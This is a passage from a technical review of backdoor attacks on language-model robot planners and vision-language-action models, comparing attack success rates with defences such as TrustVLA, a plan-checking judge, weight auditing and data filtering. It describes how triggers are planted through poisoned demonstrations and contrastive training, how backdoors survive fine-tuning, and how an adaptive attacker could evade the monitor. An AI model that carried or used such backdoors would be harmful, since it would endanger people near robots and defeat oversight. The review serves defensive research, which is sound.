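The model receives only the current image, so if the knife leaves the view, the attack can continue only through the written record. Erasing the knife from later images might therefore not stop an attack that has already started.

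The trigger, a knife, looks different from every angle, and ordinary fine-tuning produced an unreliable backdoor. Zhan and colleagues added a second stage, contrastive trigger learning, which trains the model on pairs of images from the same point in a task, one with the trigger and one without. The model learns to prefer the attacker's action when the trigger is present and the normal action when it is absent. The table compares the results with and without this stage.

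| Model | Simulator | Clean success, honest fine-tuning | Clean success, full attack | ASR without contrastive stage | ASR, full attack | False activations without contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | VAB-OmniGibson | 17% | 18% | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | EB-ALFRED | 32% | 34% | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | VAB-OmniGibson | 19% | 23% | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% |
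| InternVL3 8B | EB-ALFRED | 24% | 26% | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

With the contrastive stage, the false activation rate was zero in all four tests. The backdoored agents also did slightly better at normal tasks than agents trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who compared success rates would have no reason to suspect them. They completed at most 34% of their normal household tasks but carried out the attacker's task in 59% to 81% of trials. The attack success rate counts only trials in which the knife or vase ended up where the attacker wanted it, so ordinary failures don't inflate it.

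In VAB-OmniGibson, the images have labelled boxes around objects, including the knife, which makes the trigger easier to recognise. The attack still worked in EB-ALFRED, where the images have no such boxes. The backdoor also activated in 92.3% of trials with a knife in an unusual place, such as a bathroom or a garden.

GPT-4o was harder to attack. At first it didn't learn to respond to the trigger, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to its safety training. Further fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 32.4% in VAB-OmniGibson and 55.8% in EB-ALFRED. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support the contrastive stage for images, so these figures may understate how often the full attack would succeed.

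Zhan and colleagues tested three defences, including activation clustering and an added instruction not to take harmful actions. Activation clustering caught 45% of the backdoored actions but also flagged 35% of the normal ones. The instruction lowered the ASR of Qwen2-VL in VAB-OmniGibson from 77.9% to 64.7%, which they describe as a modest effect. In a separate test, rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning lowered the ASR to 65.9%. Even the modest effect of the safety instruction may therefore have come mainly from making the prompt different from the one used in training.

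The third defence, further fine-tuning on normal tasks, reduced the ASR to zero after a small number of steps. Zhan and colleagues consider this impractical for many users because it can require as much computing power as fine-tuning a full VLM. That may be true for a hobbyist, but a company that deploys household robots could probably do it. The attack itself used adapters on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more serious limitation is that the paper doesn't report the clean success rate after this fine-tuning or test the defence against a backdoor trained to survive it. Zhan and colleagues also discuss blurring the images, but they expect it to harm normal performance and did not test it.

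### Checking the plan before the robot moves

None of these defences makes much use of the readable plan, but *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tests one that does. The paper's planner turns an instruction into a short command with a speed, a turning rate and a duration. ROS 2, software that passes messages between a robot's programs, delivers the command to the wheels. The trigger is the phrase "robot car". The planner issues the correct command for "Move the car forward", but for "Move the robot car forward" it issues a command to turn left.

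A malicious command from a backdoored planner has the correct format and comes from an authorised source, so format checks and authentication both accept it. Backdoors that changed only an intermediate sentence did not reliably affect the robot's movement. Backdoors that produced a finished command had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 83%, with more than 93% accuracy on normal instructions, in a simulator and on a small physical car.

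As a defence, a second language model checks the proposed command against the instruction and blocks it if the two disagree. This reduced the ASR to 20%, but increased the time from instruction to movement from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. The commands in the paper's examples last one second each, so a car that needed a series of them would spend most of its time waiting. The drop in ASR also doesn't measure recovery, because blocking a wrong turn doesn't complete the journey.

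The second model can detect only a contradiction between the instruction and the command. Suppose that the instruction is to continue along the road and a backdoored planner accelerates towards a bin, as in the driving tests by Jiao and colleagues. The command does not contradict the instruction, and the second model is not told about the bin. To detect the danger, it would need a description of the scene, which could contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues warn that a planner and a judge from the same model family may share a weakness. A judge built from the same backdoored model could also approve the harmful plan.

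Fixed rules avoid this problem. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), one of the defences in the survey by Liu and colleagues, translates safety requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. It then removes actions that break those rules. A rule against putting knives on beds would stop the VirtualHome attack whatever its trigger. But someone has to think of the rule first, and this one would not stop the BEAT agent from putting a knife on the sofa.

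The planner's written reasoning may also help reveal a backdoor. The backdoored BEAT agents cite a "KNIFE law" to justify their actions, and Jiao and colleagues trained a similar false law about grey bins into their planner. A monitor that looked for unfamiliar rules in the reasoning might catch both attacks, but neither paper tests one. An attacker could leave out the false law, though this might make the attack less effective. In the bin attack, a distinct style of reasoning for triggered scenes helped raise the ASR from 18% to 78% while keeping false activations low.

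### Robots that exchange messages

In a team of robots, one planner's output can become another's input. For example, one robot may report that an aisle is clear or ask a teammate to take over a delivery, and the receiving robot's planner reads the message as text.

Research on attacks through these messages has mostly concerned injected commands and robots that an attacker has already taken over. Liu and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to 15 August 2026, describes *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), in which a prompt injection spreads from one agent to others, and InfectBot (2026), in which one compromised robot causes the rest of the team to act unsafely. Both papers used simulated teams. A backdoor could compromise the first robot in such an attack, but the survey lists no backdoor attacks or defences for communication between robots.

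The survey files backdoors under the model supply chain, and none of its entries there also has the label for communication between robots. The survey doesn't claim to be complete, so an experiment of this kind may still exist. The backdoored StarCraft teams are not a substitute, because their agents respond to one another's movements, not to written messages.

### When the backdoored robot sends valid messages

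Liu and colleagues list only general defences for robot teams. Some would limit the damage from a backdoor, but none is designed to detect one. Suppose three robots work in a warehouse, and robot A has a backdoor triggered by a sign on a pallet.

A digital signature on each message proves that it came from A, but not whether A's backdoor is active. The CPV Gate (2026), which its developers tested in a multi-robot simulation, also checks each message's claim against independent evidence. If A falsely reports that an aisle is clear, robot B may be able to detect the error with its own camera. If no other robot can see the aisle, there may be nothing to check the report against. A could also do harm without making a false claim, for example by accepting an urgent delivery and then taking the longest route.

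A true message could also carry a trigger. Suppose B's planner also has a backdoor, and A reports a clear aisle in a sentence containing B's trigger phrase. The signature is valid and the aisle is clear, so both checks would accept the message. In the experiments by Jiao and colleagues, the retrieved notes were accurate and still activated the backdoor. Rewriting every message in a fixed format before the planner reads it might remove a rare phrase, but it would not remove a trigger that consists of the reported facts.

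Isolation gives each robot's language model a separate context, so malicious text in robot A's prompt does not automatically reach robot B. This would help against an injection that spreads by copying itself. It would not remove a backdoor from the weights of A's model, and B still has to read some of A's messages to cooperate with A.

Byzantine-resilient coordination is designed for teams in which some members may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different reports to different teammates. The robots compare reports and act on what enough of them support, so a single backdoored robot that sends a false report would usually be outvoted. These methods tolerate only a limited number of faulty members, often fewer than a third of the team. If every robot runs the same backdoored model, the team could exceed that limit as soon as all the robots see the trigger. They would then send matching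 false reports, and the team would act on them.

Other protections act after a robot has misbehaved. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) lets robots accuse one another and build a shared blocklist without a central controller. *RoboRebound* (2025) is designed to limit how long a compromised robot can keep interacting with the team. Both could reduce repeated harm, but a backdoored robot behaves normally until its trigger appears, so the team may have no grounds to exclude it before the first attack.

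## BadVLA and INFUSE: robot models made to fail, and the TrustVLA defence

A vision-language-action model (VLA), unlike a language-model planner, produces no written plan that a defender could check, so to stop a backdoor before the arm moves, the defender has to look for it in the image or in the network's internal signals. BadVLA and INFUSE are attacks that make a VLA fail its task when a trigger comes into view. Fu and colleagues developed the TrustVLA defence by studying what both attacks do inside the model.

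### BadVLA: features the policy has never seen

The BadVLA attacker trains the model in two stages. The first stage changes only the layer that passes image features to the language model, and uses an untouched copy of the original model as a reference. Training keeps the features of ordinary images close to those of the copy and pushes the features of images with the trigger far away. *BadVLA* measures the result by comparing the features of the same image with and without the trigger. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it.

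In the second stage, the attacker freezes that layer and trains the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations. The model learns to do its tasks well but not how to respond to the features the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the actions become erratic and the task fails.

The attacker never chooses a particular harmful action, so trigger inversion has no fixed output to search for. The arm also tends to start normally and drift off course over many steps, so a monitor that tracks only its movements might detect the attack late.

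With OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.3% for a block of pixels, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick. The robot completed no triggered rollouts in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and suite, and 5% in the other two. Without the trigger, it completed 93.3% to 100%. Nearly all these rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so each probably comes from about 60 rollouts. This sample is small, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. On SpatialVLA, the ASR in three simulated tasks was 87.5% to 100%.

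### INFUSE: surviving the user's own training

People who download a VLA usually fine-tune it for their own robot and tasks, which might remove a backdoor. *BadVLA* tested this by planting the backdoor in a model for one LIBERO suite and then fine-tuning the model for another. Across twelve such combinations, the ASR was between 71.2% and 100%. The paper's formula lowers the ASR when trigger-free success falls, and all twelve figures match a triggered success rate of zero, so even the lowest figure doesn't mean that the backdoor weakened.

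In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data and got a very different result. The model's average ASR on LIBERO was only 31.7%, and the robot completed 54% to 68% of triggered rollouts. The researchers argue that BadVLA works only if the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. *BadVLA* does not specify whether the altered layer stayed frozen during its own fine-tuning test. If it did, that could account for some of the disagreement.

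INFUSE assumes an attacker who publishes a base model and has no control over it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a clean model for several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision network, the language model and the layer that connects them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces the actions and the part that reads the robot's joint positions. INFUSE plants the backdoor only in the three parts that changed little. The poisoned demonstrations pair an everyday object, such as a blue mug, with harmful actions.

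The table gives the average ASR after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model and test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulator | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, physical arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because the trigger had few successes to prevent. A model with no backdoor completed only 29.3% of its trials on the physical arm and fewer than 30% in three of the four SimplerEnv tasks.

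A further experiment supports the idea that the backdoor's location matters. The ASR after fine-tuning was 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the whole model, but 10.8% when they planted it only in the parts that change most during fine-tuning. Location can't be the whole explanation, though, because the layer that BadVLA alters is one of the parts they found to be stable. INFUSE also trains the model to take particular harmful actions, which may make its backdoor more durable. However, the ASR in these tests counts task failures, so it doesn't measure how often the robot did what the attacker chose.

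### Compression, noise and weight auditing

The simplest defences change every image before the model receives it, by compressing it as a JPEG file or adding random noise. Weight auditing compares the suspect model with a clean base model and resets the modules whose weights differ most. The table compares the attack success rates (ASRs) in the papers that introduced the attacks with those that Fu and colleagues measured when they repeated the tests.

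| Defence | BadVLA, original paper | BadVLA, repeated | INFUSE, original paper | INFUSE, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 20% | 97.7% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Noise, strength 0.08 | 94.1% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Weight auditing, 20% of modules reset | – | 99.9% | 90.4% | 60.1% |

The small drops for BadVLA in the original paper again come from the formula. The strongest noise lowered the robot's average success without the trigger from 95.8% to 91.3%, but it had no visible effect on the backdoor, since the figures still match a success rate of zero with the trigger. This is not surprising, because a mug remains recognisable in a blurry or grainy picture.

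The two results for weight auditing on INFUSE are hard to reconcile. In the repeated test, the robot completed 77.2% of triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial and 61.4% on LIBERO-Object, but only 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 15.0% on LIBERO-10. The papers use different ASR formulas, but this difference can't explain such a large gap. They may have used different poisoned models or divided the models into modules differently.

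Weight auditing also needs a clean base model, and a user who has downloaded a model poisoned with INFUSE may have only the poisoned version to compare against. The ranking could also be misleading, because fine-tuning mostly changes the parts that produce the actions, so these may appear at the top although the backdoor is elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking instead for modules that change unusually little, but they did not test this.

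### How TrustVLA raises an alarm

TrustVLA leaves the weights alone and examines the model each time the robot queries it. OpenVLA divides the camera image into a 16×16 grid and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that passes through the network's layers. For each token and layer, TrustVLA takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and feeds it to the model's own output layer. This gives a score $\mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{h}$ for each of the $V$ entries in the model's vocabulary. The defence then computes

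$$e_k = \exp(\mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{h}), \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{V}(e_k+1), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{V}{S+V}.$$

The values $e_k + 1$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. $S$ grows with the amount of evidence. The epistemic uncertainty, EU, is ½ when there is no evidence and falls towards zero as $S$ grows. Fu and colleagues use EU as a warning signal, not as a calibrated probability.

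If $V = 4$ and three squares of the image have a total evidence ($\sum e_k$) of 4, 12 and 36, their uncertainties are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.09, so the model distinguishes clearly between them. If a trigger adds 1,000 to each total, all three uncertainties fall to about 0.004 and the differences almost disappear. Fu and colleagues found this kind of flattening in the late layers of models poisoned with BadVLA or INFUSE.

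The alarm depends on a score with three parts:

$$R = r_{\text{collapse}} + r_{\text{evidence}} + r_{\text{early}}.$$

The collapse term rises when the average and minimum uncertainty are low. The evidence term rises when the model's accumulated evidence is high, both at its peak and in the late layers. The early term measures how much the uncertainty varies across the image in the first layer. The defence scales each statistic by its normal range in clean rollouts. None of these statistics directly measures how even the uncertainty is in the late layers, although the paper presents this evenness as a main sign of a backdoor. A model that simply became more confident everywhere would also raise the score.

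TrustVLA raises an alarm when $R$ exceeds a threshold set from clean rollouts alone:

$$\tau = Q_q(R_{\text{clean}}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(R_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $Q_q$ is a high quantile of the clean scores, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) adds a margin.

### Finding the trigger and painting over it

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the part of the image that caused it. For each square of the image, it divides the attention the square receives in the late layers by the attention the square receives across all layers. It takes the squares with the highest ratios, normally eight, as candidates and groups them into regions of up to 16 squares, or about 6% of the image.

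Attention alone can't identify the trigger, because the model also attends to the objects it needs for the task. TrustVLA therefore covers each candidate region $\mathcal{S}$ in turn and recomputes the score. A region passes only if covering it brings the score back to normal:

$$R(M_{\mathcal{S}}(\mathbf{X})) \le \tau,$$

where $M_{\mathcal{S}}(\mathbf{X})$ is the image with the region covered. Among the regions that pass, the defence prefers one that is small and lowers the score a lot.

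Suppose the threshold is 5 and an image containing a bowl and a red mug scores 9. Covering the bowl lowers the score to 8.7, so TrustVLA rejects the bowl region. Covering the mug lowers it to 3, so TrustVLA accepts the mug region. It then removes the mug by inpainting, which fills the region with plausible background, and sends the repaired image to the policy. If TrustVLA accepts no region, it enters a fail-safe mode and does not attempt a repair.

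Fu and colleagues call a region that passes this test a compact causal footprint. The test shows that the region causes the high score, but not that it causes the robot's wrong action. The paper also has a theorem that bounds how far the repaired action can be from the normal one, assuming that the scores separate clean and triggered images, that the right region is among the candidates and that inpainting restores nearly normal features. Any of these assumptions can fail, so evidence that the defence works has to come from experiments.

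### Relative ASR

Fu and colleagues measure the damage that remains after the defence as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rel}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{S_{\text{no trigger}} - S_{\text{trigger}}}{S_{\text{no trigger}}}\right),$$

where both success rates belong to the defended robot. On LIBERO-10 with BadVLA, the defended robot completed 92.8% of rollouts without the trigger and 84.0% with it. The relative ASR is $(92.8 - 84.0)/92.8$, or 9.5%.

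A low value can also mean that the defence has left the robot unable to do its tasks. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of the network that look suspicious, left an INFUSE model unable to complete any of 500 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial, with or without the trigger. The formula would give this result a perfect score of zero. Fu and colleagues recognise this problem and leave Fine-Pruning out of their main comparison. Anyone who uses the measure should also report trigger-free success, as Fu and colleagues do for OpenVLA.

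### Results in simulation

The main tests used OpenVLA, with 500 rollouts for each condition.

| Attack | Suite | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Relative ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Spatial | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
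| INFUSE | LIBERO-Object | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Goal | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-10 | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

With the defence, the average relative ASR fell from 100% for both attacks to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, and the robot's normal skill hardly changed. The defence did much better than compression, noise and weight auditing, and the robot finished its original task instead of stopping.

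TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE, and it raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. If those clean rollouts were independent, the underlying rate of false alarms would very likely be below 0.15%. But they came from the same simulated tasks as the rollouts used to set the threshold, so they are weak evidence of how often TrustVLA would raise false alarms in a room where the light changes or someone leaves a new object on the table. A separate test added a harmless white or grey patch to the image and produced no alarms, but it covered only 20 rollouts of one task for each patch.

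The defence could also raise many false alarms if a user calibrates it on only a handful of clean examples. In a test on stored measurements, the false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean samples, 4.5% with 20 and 2.5% with 40. These rates are for individual samples, so they are not comparable with the rates for whole rollouts.

A generic anomaly detector also caught every triggered sample in this test. With 40 clean samples, its false alarm rate was 3.0%, almost as low as TrustVLA's. These attacks may therefore be fairly easy to detect, at least for BadVLA, whose training is designed to push triggered features far from normal ones. A backdoor that disturbs the features less could be much harder to detect, which may be why TrustVLA missed nearly all the DropVLA rollouts in the *TMT* comparison.

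Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported in their work on Bera, an earlier defence, that backdoors redirect attention in the deep layers. This is some evidence for the shift in attention, but it isn't independent confirmation because three of them also worked on TrustVLA.

Fu and colleagues also applied TrustVLA to a BadVLA-poisoned π0.5, a VLA that produces its actions in a different way. The relative ASR, measured against the undefended model's trigger-free success, was 0.44% on LIBERO-Spatial, 6.04% on LIBERO-Object, 11.80% on LIBERO-Goal and 24.06% on LIBERO-10. They describe this as a check, without special tuning, that the method can transfer. The paper does not report how well the defended π0.5 performed without a trigger, so any harm to its normal skill is unknown. A trial on a physical arm also produced partial recovery.

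### Why some repairs fail

Most of the remaining failures happened after a correct alarm. When Fu and colleagues gave the defence the true position of the BadVLA trigger, average triggered success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, so much of the loss came from covering the wrong region or only part of the right one.

In a closer analysis of 50 triggered LIBERO-10 rollouts, TrustVLA detected all 50, and the robot completed its task in 45. All five failures were in two tasks, one with a mug and a pudding that had to go beside a plate, and the other with a book that had to go into a compartment. In both, the robot needs to see objects close to the region that the defence paints over.

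The method for choosing the region had a large effect. In a test with 200 triggered rollouts per suite, attention alone averaged 74.0% success, compared with 88.4% for the full method. The full method's last step, which merges neighbouring regions that lower the score by similar amounts, raised success on LIBERO-10 from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on LIBERO-Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%. Fu and colleagues fixed their settings before the final tests, but their intended user has no triggered rollouts and so couldn't discover a trade-off like this. Results on attacks not used to develop the method are therefore better evidence of how it would handle an unknown backdoor.

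### The time a repair takes

An ordinary policy query took 103 to 114 milliseconds on average. Monitoring added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds in clean rollouts, and the whole defence added 16 to 50 milliseconds in triggered ones. The search for the trigger ran on only 2.7% to 7.5% of queries in triggered rollouts. Dividing the extra time by that share gives roughly 340 to 420 milliseconds per search, three to four times as long as an ordinary query. That delay is probably acceptable for a slow arm, but it is too long for a robot catching a falling cup.

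TrustVLA ran a new search on fewer than 10% of queries, so if the trigger stayed in view throughout, the robot must have coped with it on the rest without one. TrustVLA may reuse a region it has already found, but the paper doesn't explain this. Reuse would work for a patch fixed in the image, but less well for a mug seen by a camera that moves with the arm. The paper also doesn't report the detection delay, so it is unclear how far the arm had moved before the first alarm.

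### An attacker who knows the defence

Fu and colleagues ran a small test with an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoor to keep TrustVLA's measurements $\psi$ close to normal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\lVert \psi(x_{\text{triggered}}) - \psi(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2.$$

With $\lambda$ at either 0.1 or 0.5, TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered rollouts and raised no false alarms in 50 clean ones. The relative ASR was 6.3% with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 0.0% with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

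This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test used only one attack and one suite, and it can't isolate the effect of $\lambda$ because the two models had trained for different lengths of time. Both versions still had an ASR of 100% without the defence, so the attacker had lost none of the attack's strength and could have tried a much larger $\lambda$.

Fu and colleagues argue that a successful adaptive attack would have to meet four competing demands: keep the score normal, prevent any small region from passing the masking test, preserve the robot's normal skill and still make the task fail. But the masking test runs only after an alarm, so an attacker who keeps the score normal can ignore it and has only three demands to meet.

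An attacker could also let TrustVLA detect the trigger but choose one that it cannot remove by painting over a small region. A coloured tint covers the whole image, and if the trigger is the cup that the robot has to pick up, painting over it would hide the cup. Fu and colleagues claim recovery only for compact visual triggers, and only for users who can read the model's hidden states. They exclude triggers like the tint and the cup, triggers in the instruction, and severe changes in the surroundings. In the excluded cases, they intend TrustVLA to detect the problem and stop the robot, but they report no rollouts that test this.

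## GoBA, DropVLA and BackdoorVLA: robots that pursue the attacker's aim

A BadVLA attack succeeds if the robot fails in any way. In GoBA, DropVLA and BackdoorVLA, the attacker wants the robot to move a certain object, open its gripper at a certain moment or carry out a whole planned sequence. These backdoors can be harder to notice, because the robot may move as smoothly as it does in normal work.

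### GoBA: a different goal

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can add demonstrations to a training set but has no access to the model or its training. The paper introduces BadLIBERO, a collection of extra demonstrations for the four LIBERO suites. In each one, a human operator steered the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic-material label and put it down on the right side of the table. Each recording was still paired with the instruction for the original task, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The main tests used a 10% injection rate, which adds about five such recordings to the 50 normal ones for each task.

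The robot models kept their normal skill. In seven of the eight combinations of model and suite, clean success was higher than the baseline's, and in the eighth it was 0.3 percentage points lower. In *BadVLA*, by contrast, a model that learned from ordinary poisoned data completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. The GoBA demonstrations show a complete and sensible motion, which probably makes them easier to learn alongside the normal tasks.

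Zhou and colleagues sort triggered rollouts by whether the robot touches no object, touches the target object without finishing the attacker's task, or puts it where the attacker wanted. With the box in view, the robot model π0 finished the attacker's task in 97.0% of rollouts on average and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Both models failed the user's task in at least 97.5% of rollouts in every suite, so counting only those failures would have made them look equally vulnerable. In most of the remaining OpenVLA rollouts, the robot touched the box but did not put it where the attacker wanted.

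The attacker's success therefore depends partly on the robot's skill. In further tests with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object, the attack succeeded in 62.3% of rollouts when the trigger object was a packet of cookies, but in only 25.6% when it was a knife, which is hard to grasp. In another 59.0% of the knife rollouts, the robot attempted the attacker's task and failed, which may be no safer than succeeding.

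The packet's size in training made little difference to the strength of the attack, even at a thousandth of the original volume. But with one exception, each model responded only to the size it had seen in training. A defender who tests a suspect robot with the right object in the wrong size could therefore see nothing unusual.

The attack also needs few poisoned recordings. In a separate test, an injection rate of 2%, or one poisoned recording per task, gave 66.5% success, compared with 84.9% at 10%. At 1%, only half the tasks had a poisoned recording, and success fell to 22.9%.

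Zhou and colleagues tried one defence, which screens the data by where each recording ends. In LIBERO-Object every normal demonstration ends near the same basket, so one that ends elsewhere is suspicious. Clustering the end positions separated the poisoned recordings perfectly when the attacker's motion ended in a new place. It failed when the robot picked up the wrong object but put it in the usual basket. The paper reports 82.5% accuracy for this case, but its figures are consistent with the method accepting all 57 recordings, 47 clean and 10 poisoned. The strictest distance limit removed six of the ten poisoned recordings and 20 of the clean ones.

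Evading this filter lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. The attack reached its goal in 60.1% of rollouts with the motion that ends in the basket and 62.3% with the motion that is easy to filter out.

### DropVLA: one action at a chosen moment

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that takes over a single action, opening the gripper, without changing the robot's goal. The trigger is a red dot in the corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both. In the tests, the trigger appears when the arm has lifted an object above a set height. The attack counts as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 simulated seconds.

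They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial and varied the share of poisoned demonstrations. The table gives the ASR, averaged over three training runs.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Red dot | Word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

A 0.31% share of 432 demonstrations is little more than one. The word alone was an unreliable trigger at the two lower rates. Results varied so much between runs that it must have worked almost perfectly in some and hardly at all in others. Without a trigger, the models with the red-dot backdoor kept at least 98.5% of a clean model's success rate.

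The backdoor depends heavily on where the dot appears in the image. When Xu and colleagues moved it from the corner to the centre, the ASR fell to 0.5% for a model trained with the dot alone and to 31% for one trained with both triggers. Changing the dot's shape, size or opacity had no effect. In a test on a physical arm, the trigger was a blue cube whose position in the image shifted as the arm moved, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

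A robot opens its gripper in most tasks, so a release triggered by the attack looks normal except for its timing. Xu and colleagues suggest a check on the gripper that would delay a release if the forces or the recent motion don't fit one. Defenders wouldn't need to know the trigger. Xu and colleagues did not test the check, which would have to allow intended drops, such as letting go of rubbish above a bin.

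### BackdoorVLA: a planned sequence

Li and colleagues added the BackdoorVLA attack to their AttackVLA benchmark. Its trigger combines a popcorn container in the scene with the word "magic" in the instruction. For each task, the attacker picks another action sequence at random from the same suite and aims to make the robot carry it out when both cues are present.

The table lists the results alongside those for GoBA. Each figure is the share of triggered rollouts in which the robot did what the attacker had planned.

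| Suite | GoBA, π0 | GoBA, OpenVLA | BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | BackdoorVLA, SpatialVLA | BackdoorVLA, π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98.1% | 63.1% | 100% | 87.8% | 56.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 95.1% | 57.9% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 82.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.0% | 53.0% | 92.2% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 97.9% | 59.6% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Average | 97.0% | 58.4% | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

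BackdoorVLA's average over the three models is coincidentally also 58.4%. Its rate for π0-fast is uncertain, because the paper's introduction and its test of poisoning rates both give about 43%.

GoBA did about as well on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 as elsewhere, while BackdoorVLA did much worse there with OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. GoBA makes the robot perform the same short motion in every task, whereas BackdoorVLA makes it perform a different sequence in each, and in LIBERO-10 that sequence is long. The backdoored SpatialVLA completed only 19% of its normal LIBERO-10 tasks, about the same as its success rate on the attacker's tasks.

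Adding the second cue did not help the attacker. The word alone averaged 66.7% and the container alone 46.2%. On LIBERO-Goal with OpenVLA, the word reached 100% and the container 5.3%. The tasks in that suite share the same objects and layout, and only the instruction distinguishes them, so a model trained there probably relies heavily on the instruction. In DropVLA, by contrast, the dot was the more reliable cue when poisoned data was scarce. A defence that checks only the camera input or only the instruction would therefore miss some of these backdoors.

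### Defences tried on BackdoorVLA

Li and colleagues tested four defences with OpenVLA. Random smoothing adds noise to the image. SmoothLLM, a defence designed for language models, makes small random changes to the text. The third defence uses a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, as a judge to check the instruction for a trigger. Safe Prompting adds a sentence before the instruction, telling the robot to perform only normal tasks. The table gives the ASR under each defence.

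| Defence | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 19.2% | 75.35% |
| Random smoothing | 100% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 20.0% | 75.63% |
| SmoothLLM | 97.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 75.63% |
| Language-model judge | 77.8% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 54.67% |
| Safe Prompting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sentence that Safe Prompting adds reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but it also reduced the robot's success rate on normal tasks to 0%.

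The judge was the only defence that helped without disabling the robot, but it still left an average ASR of 54.67%. Adding image noise to the judge gave no improvement (55.95%). This is a poor result because "magic" is clearly out of place in an instruction to move a bowl, and a trigger such as "carefully" would be much harder for the judge to spot. The paper doesn't report how many clean instructions the judge rejected.

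Even a judge that caught every trigger word would not stop an attack triggered by an object on the table. In the DropVLA tests, a model trained with both a trigger word and a dot still had an ASR of 100% when the word was removed, because the dot was enough. Li and colleagues did not run that test on BackdoorVLA, so cleaning the instruction might not stop that attack either.

### TMT: two models of normal processing

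The detector in *TMT*, a paper from October 2026, monitors how the VLA processes its inputs, regardless of what the robot is trying to do. It has two parts, both trained on clean rollouts of the suspect model. One learns what normal input tokens look like, and the other learns how the tokens normally change from one layer to the next.

The token part uses flow matching, a technique from image generation. Let $X$ be the $N$ tokens that enter the VLA's main network, each a list of $d$ numbers, and let $c$ be the average token from the previous policy query. During training, the method mixes the tokens with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and a small network $f$ learns to predict the direction from the tokens to the noise:

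$$Z = (1-t)X + t\epsilon, \qquad f(Z, t; c) \approx \epsilon - X.$$

In use, the detector sets $t = 0$, so $Z$ is just $X$. The noise averages zero, which makes $-X$ the best possible prediction. The suspicion score is the distance from it:

$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}.$$

If a token begins with 2 and −1, the network should return −2 and 1, so that input and output sum to zero. If it returns −1.5 and 1.2 instead, the remainders of 0.5 and 0.2 add to the score. A network that had learned to reverse the sign of any input would give every scene a score of zero, with or without a trigger. The method therefore depends on the network being accurate only for inputs like its training data. One pass takes about 3 milliseconds.

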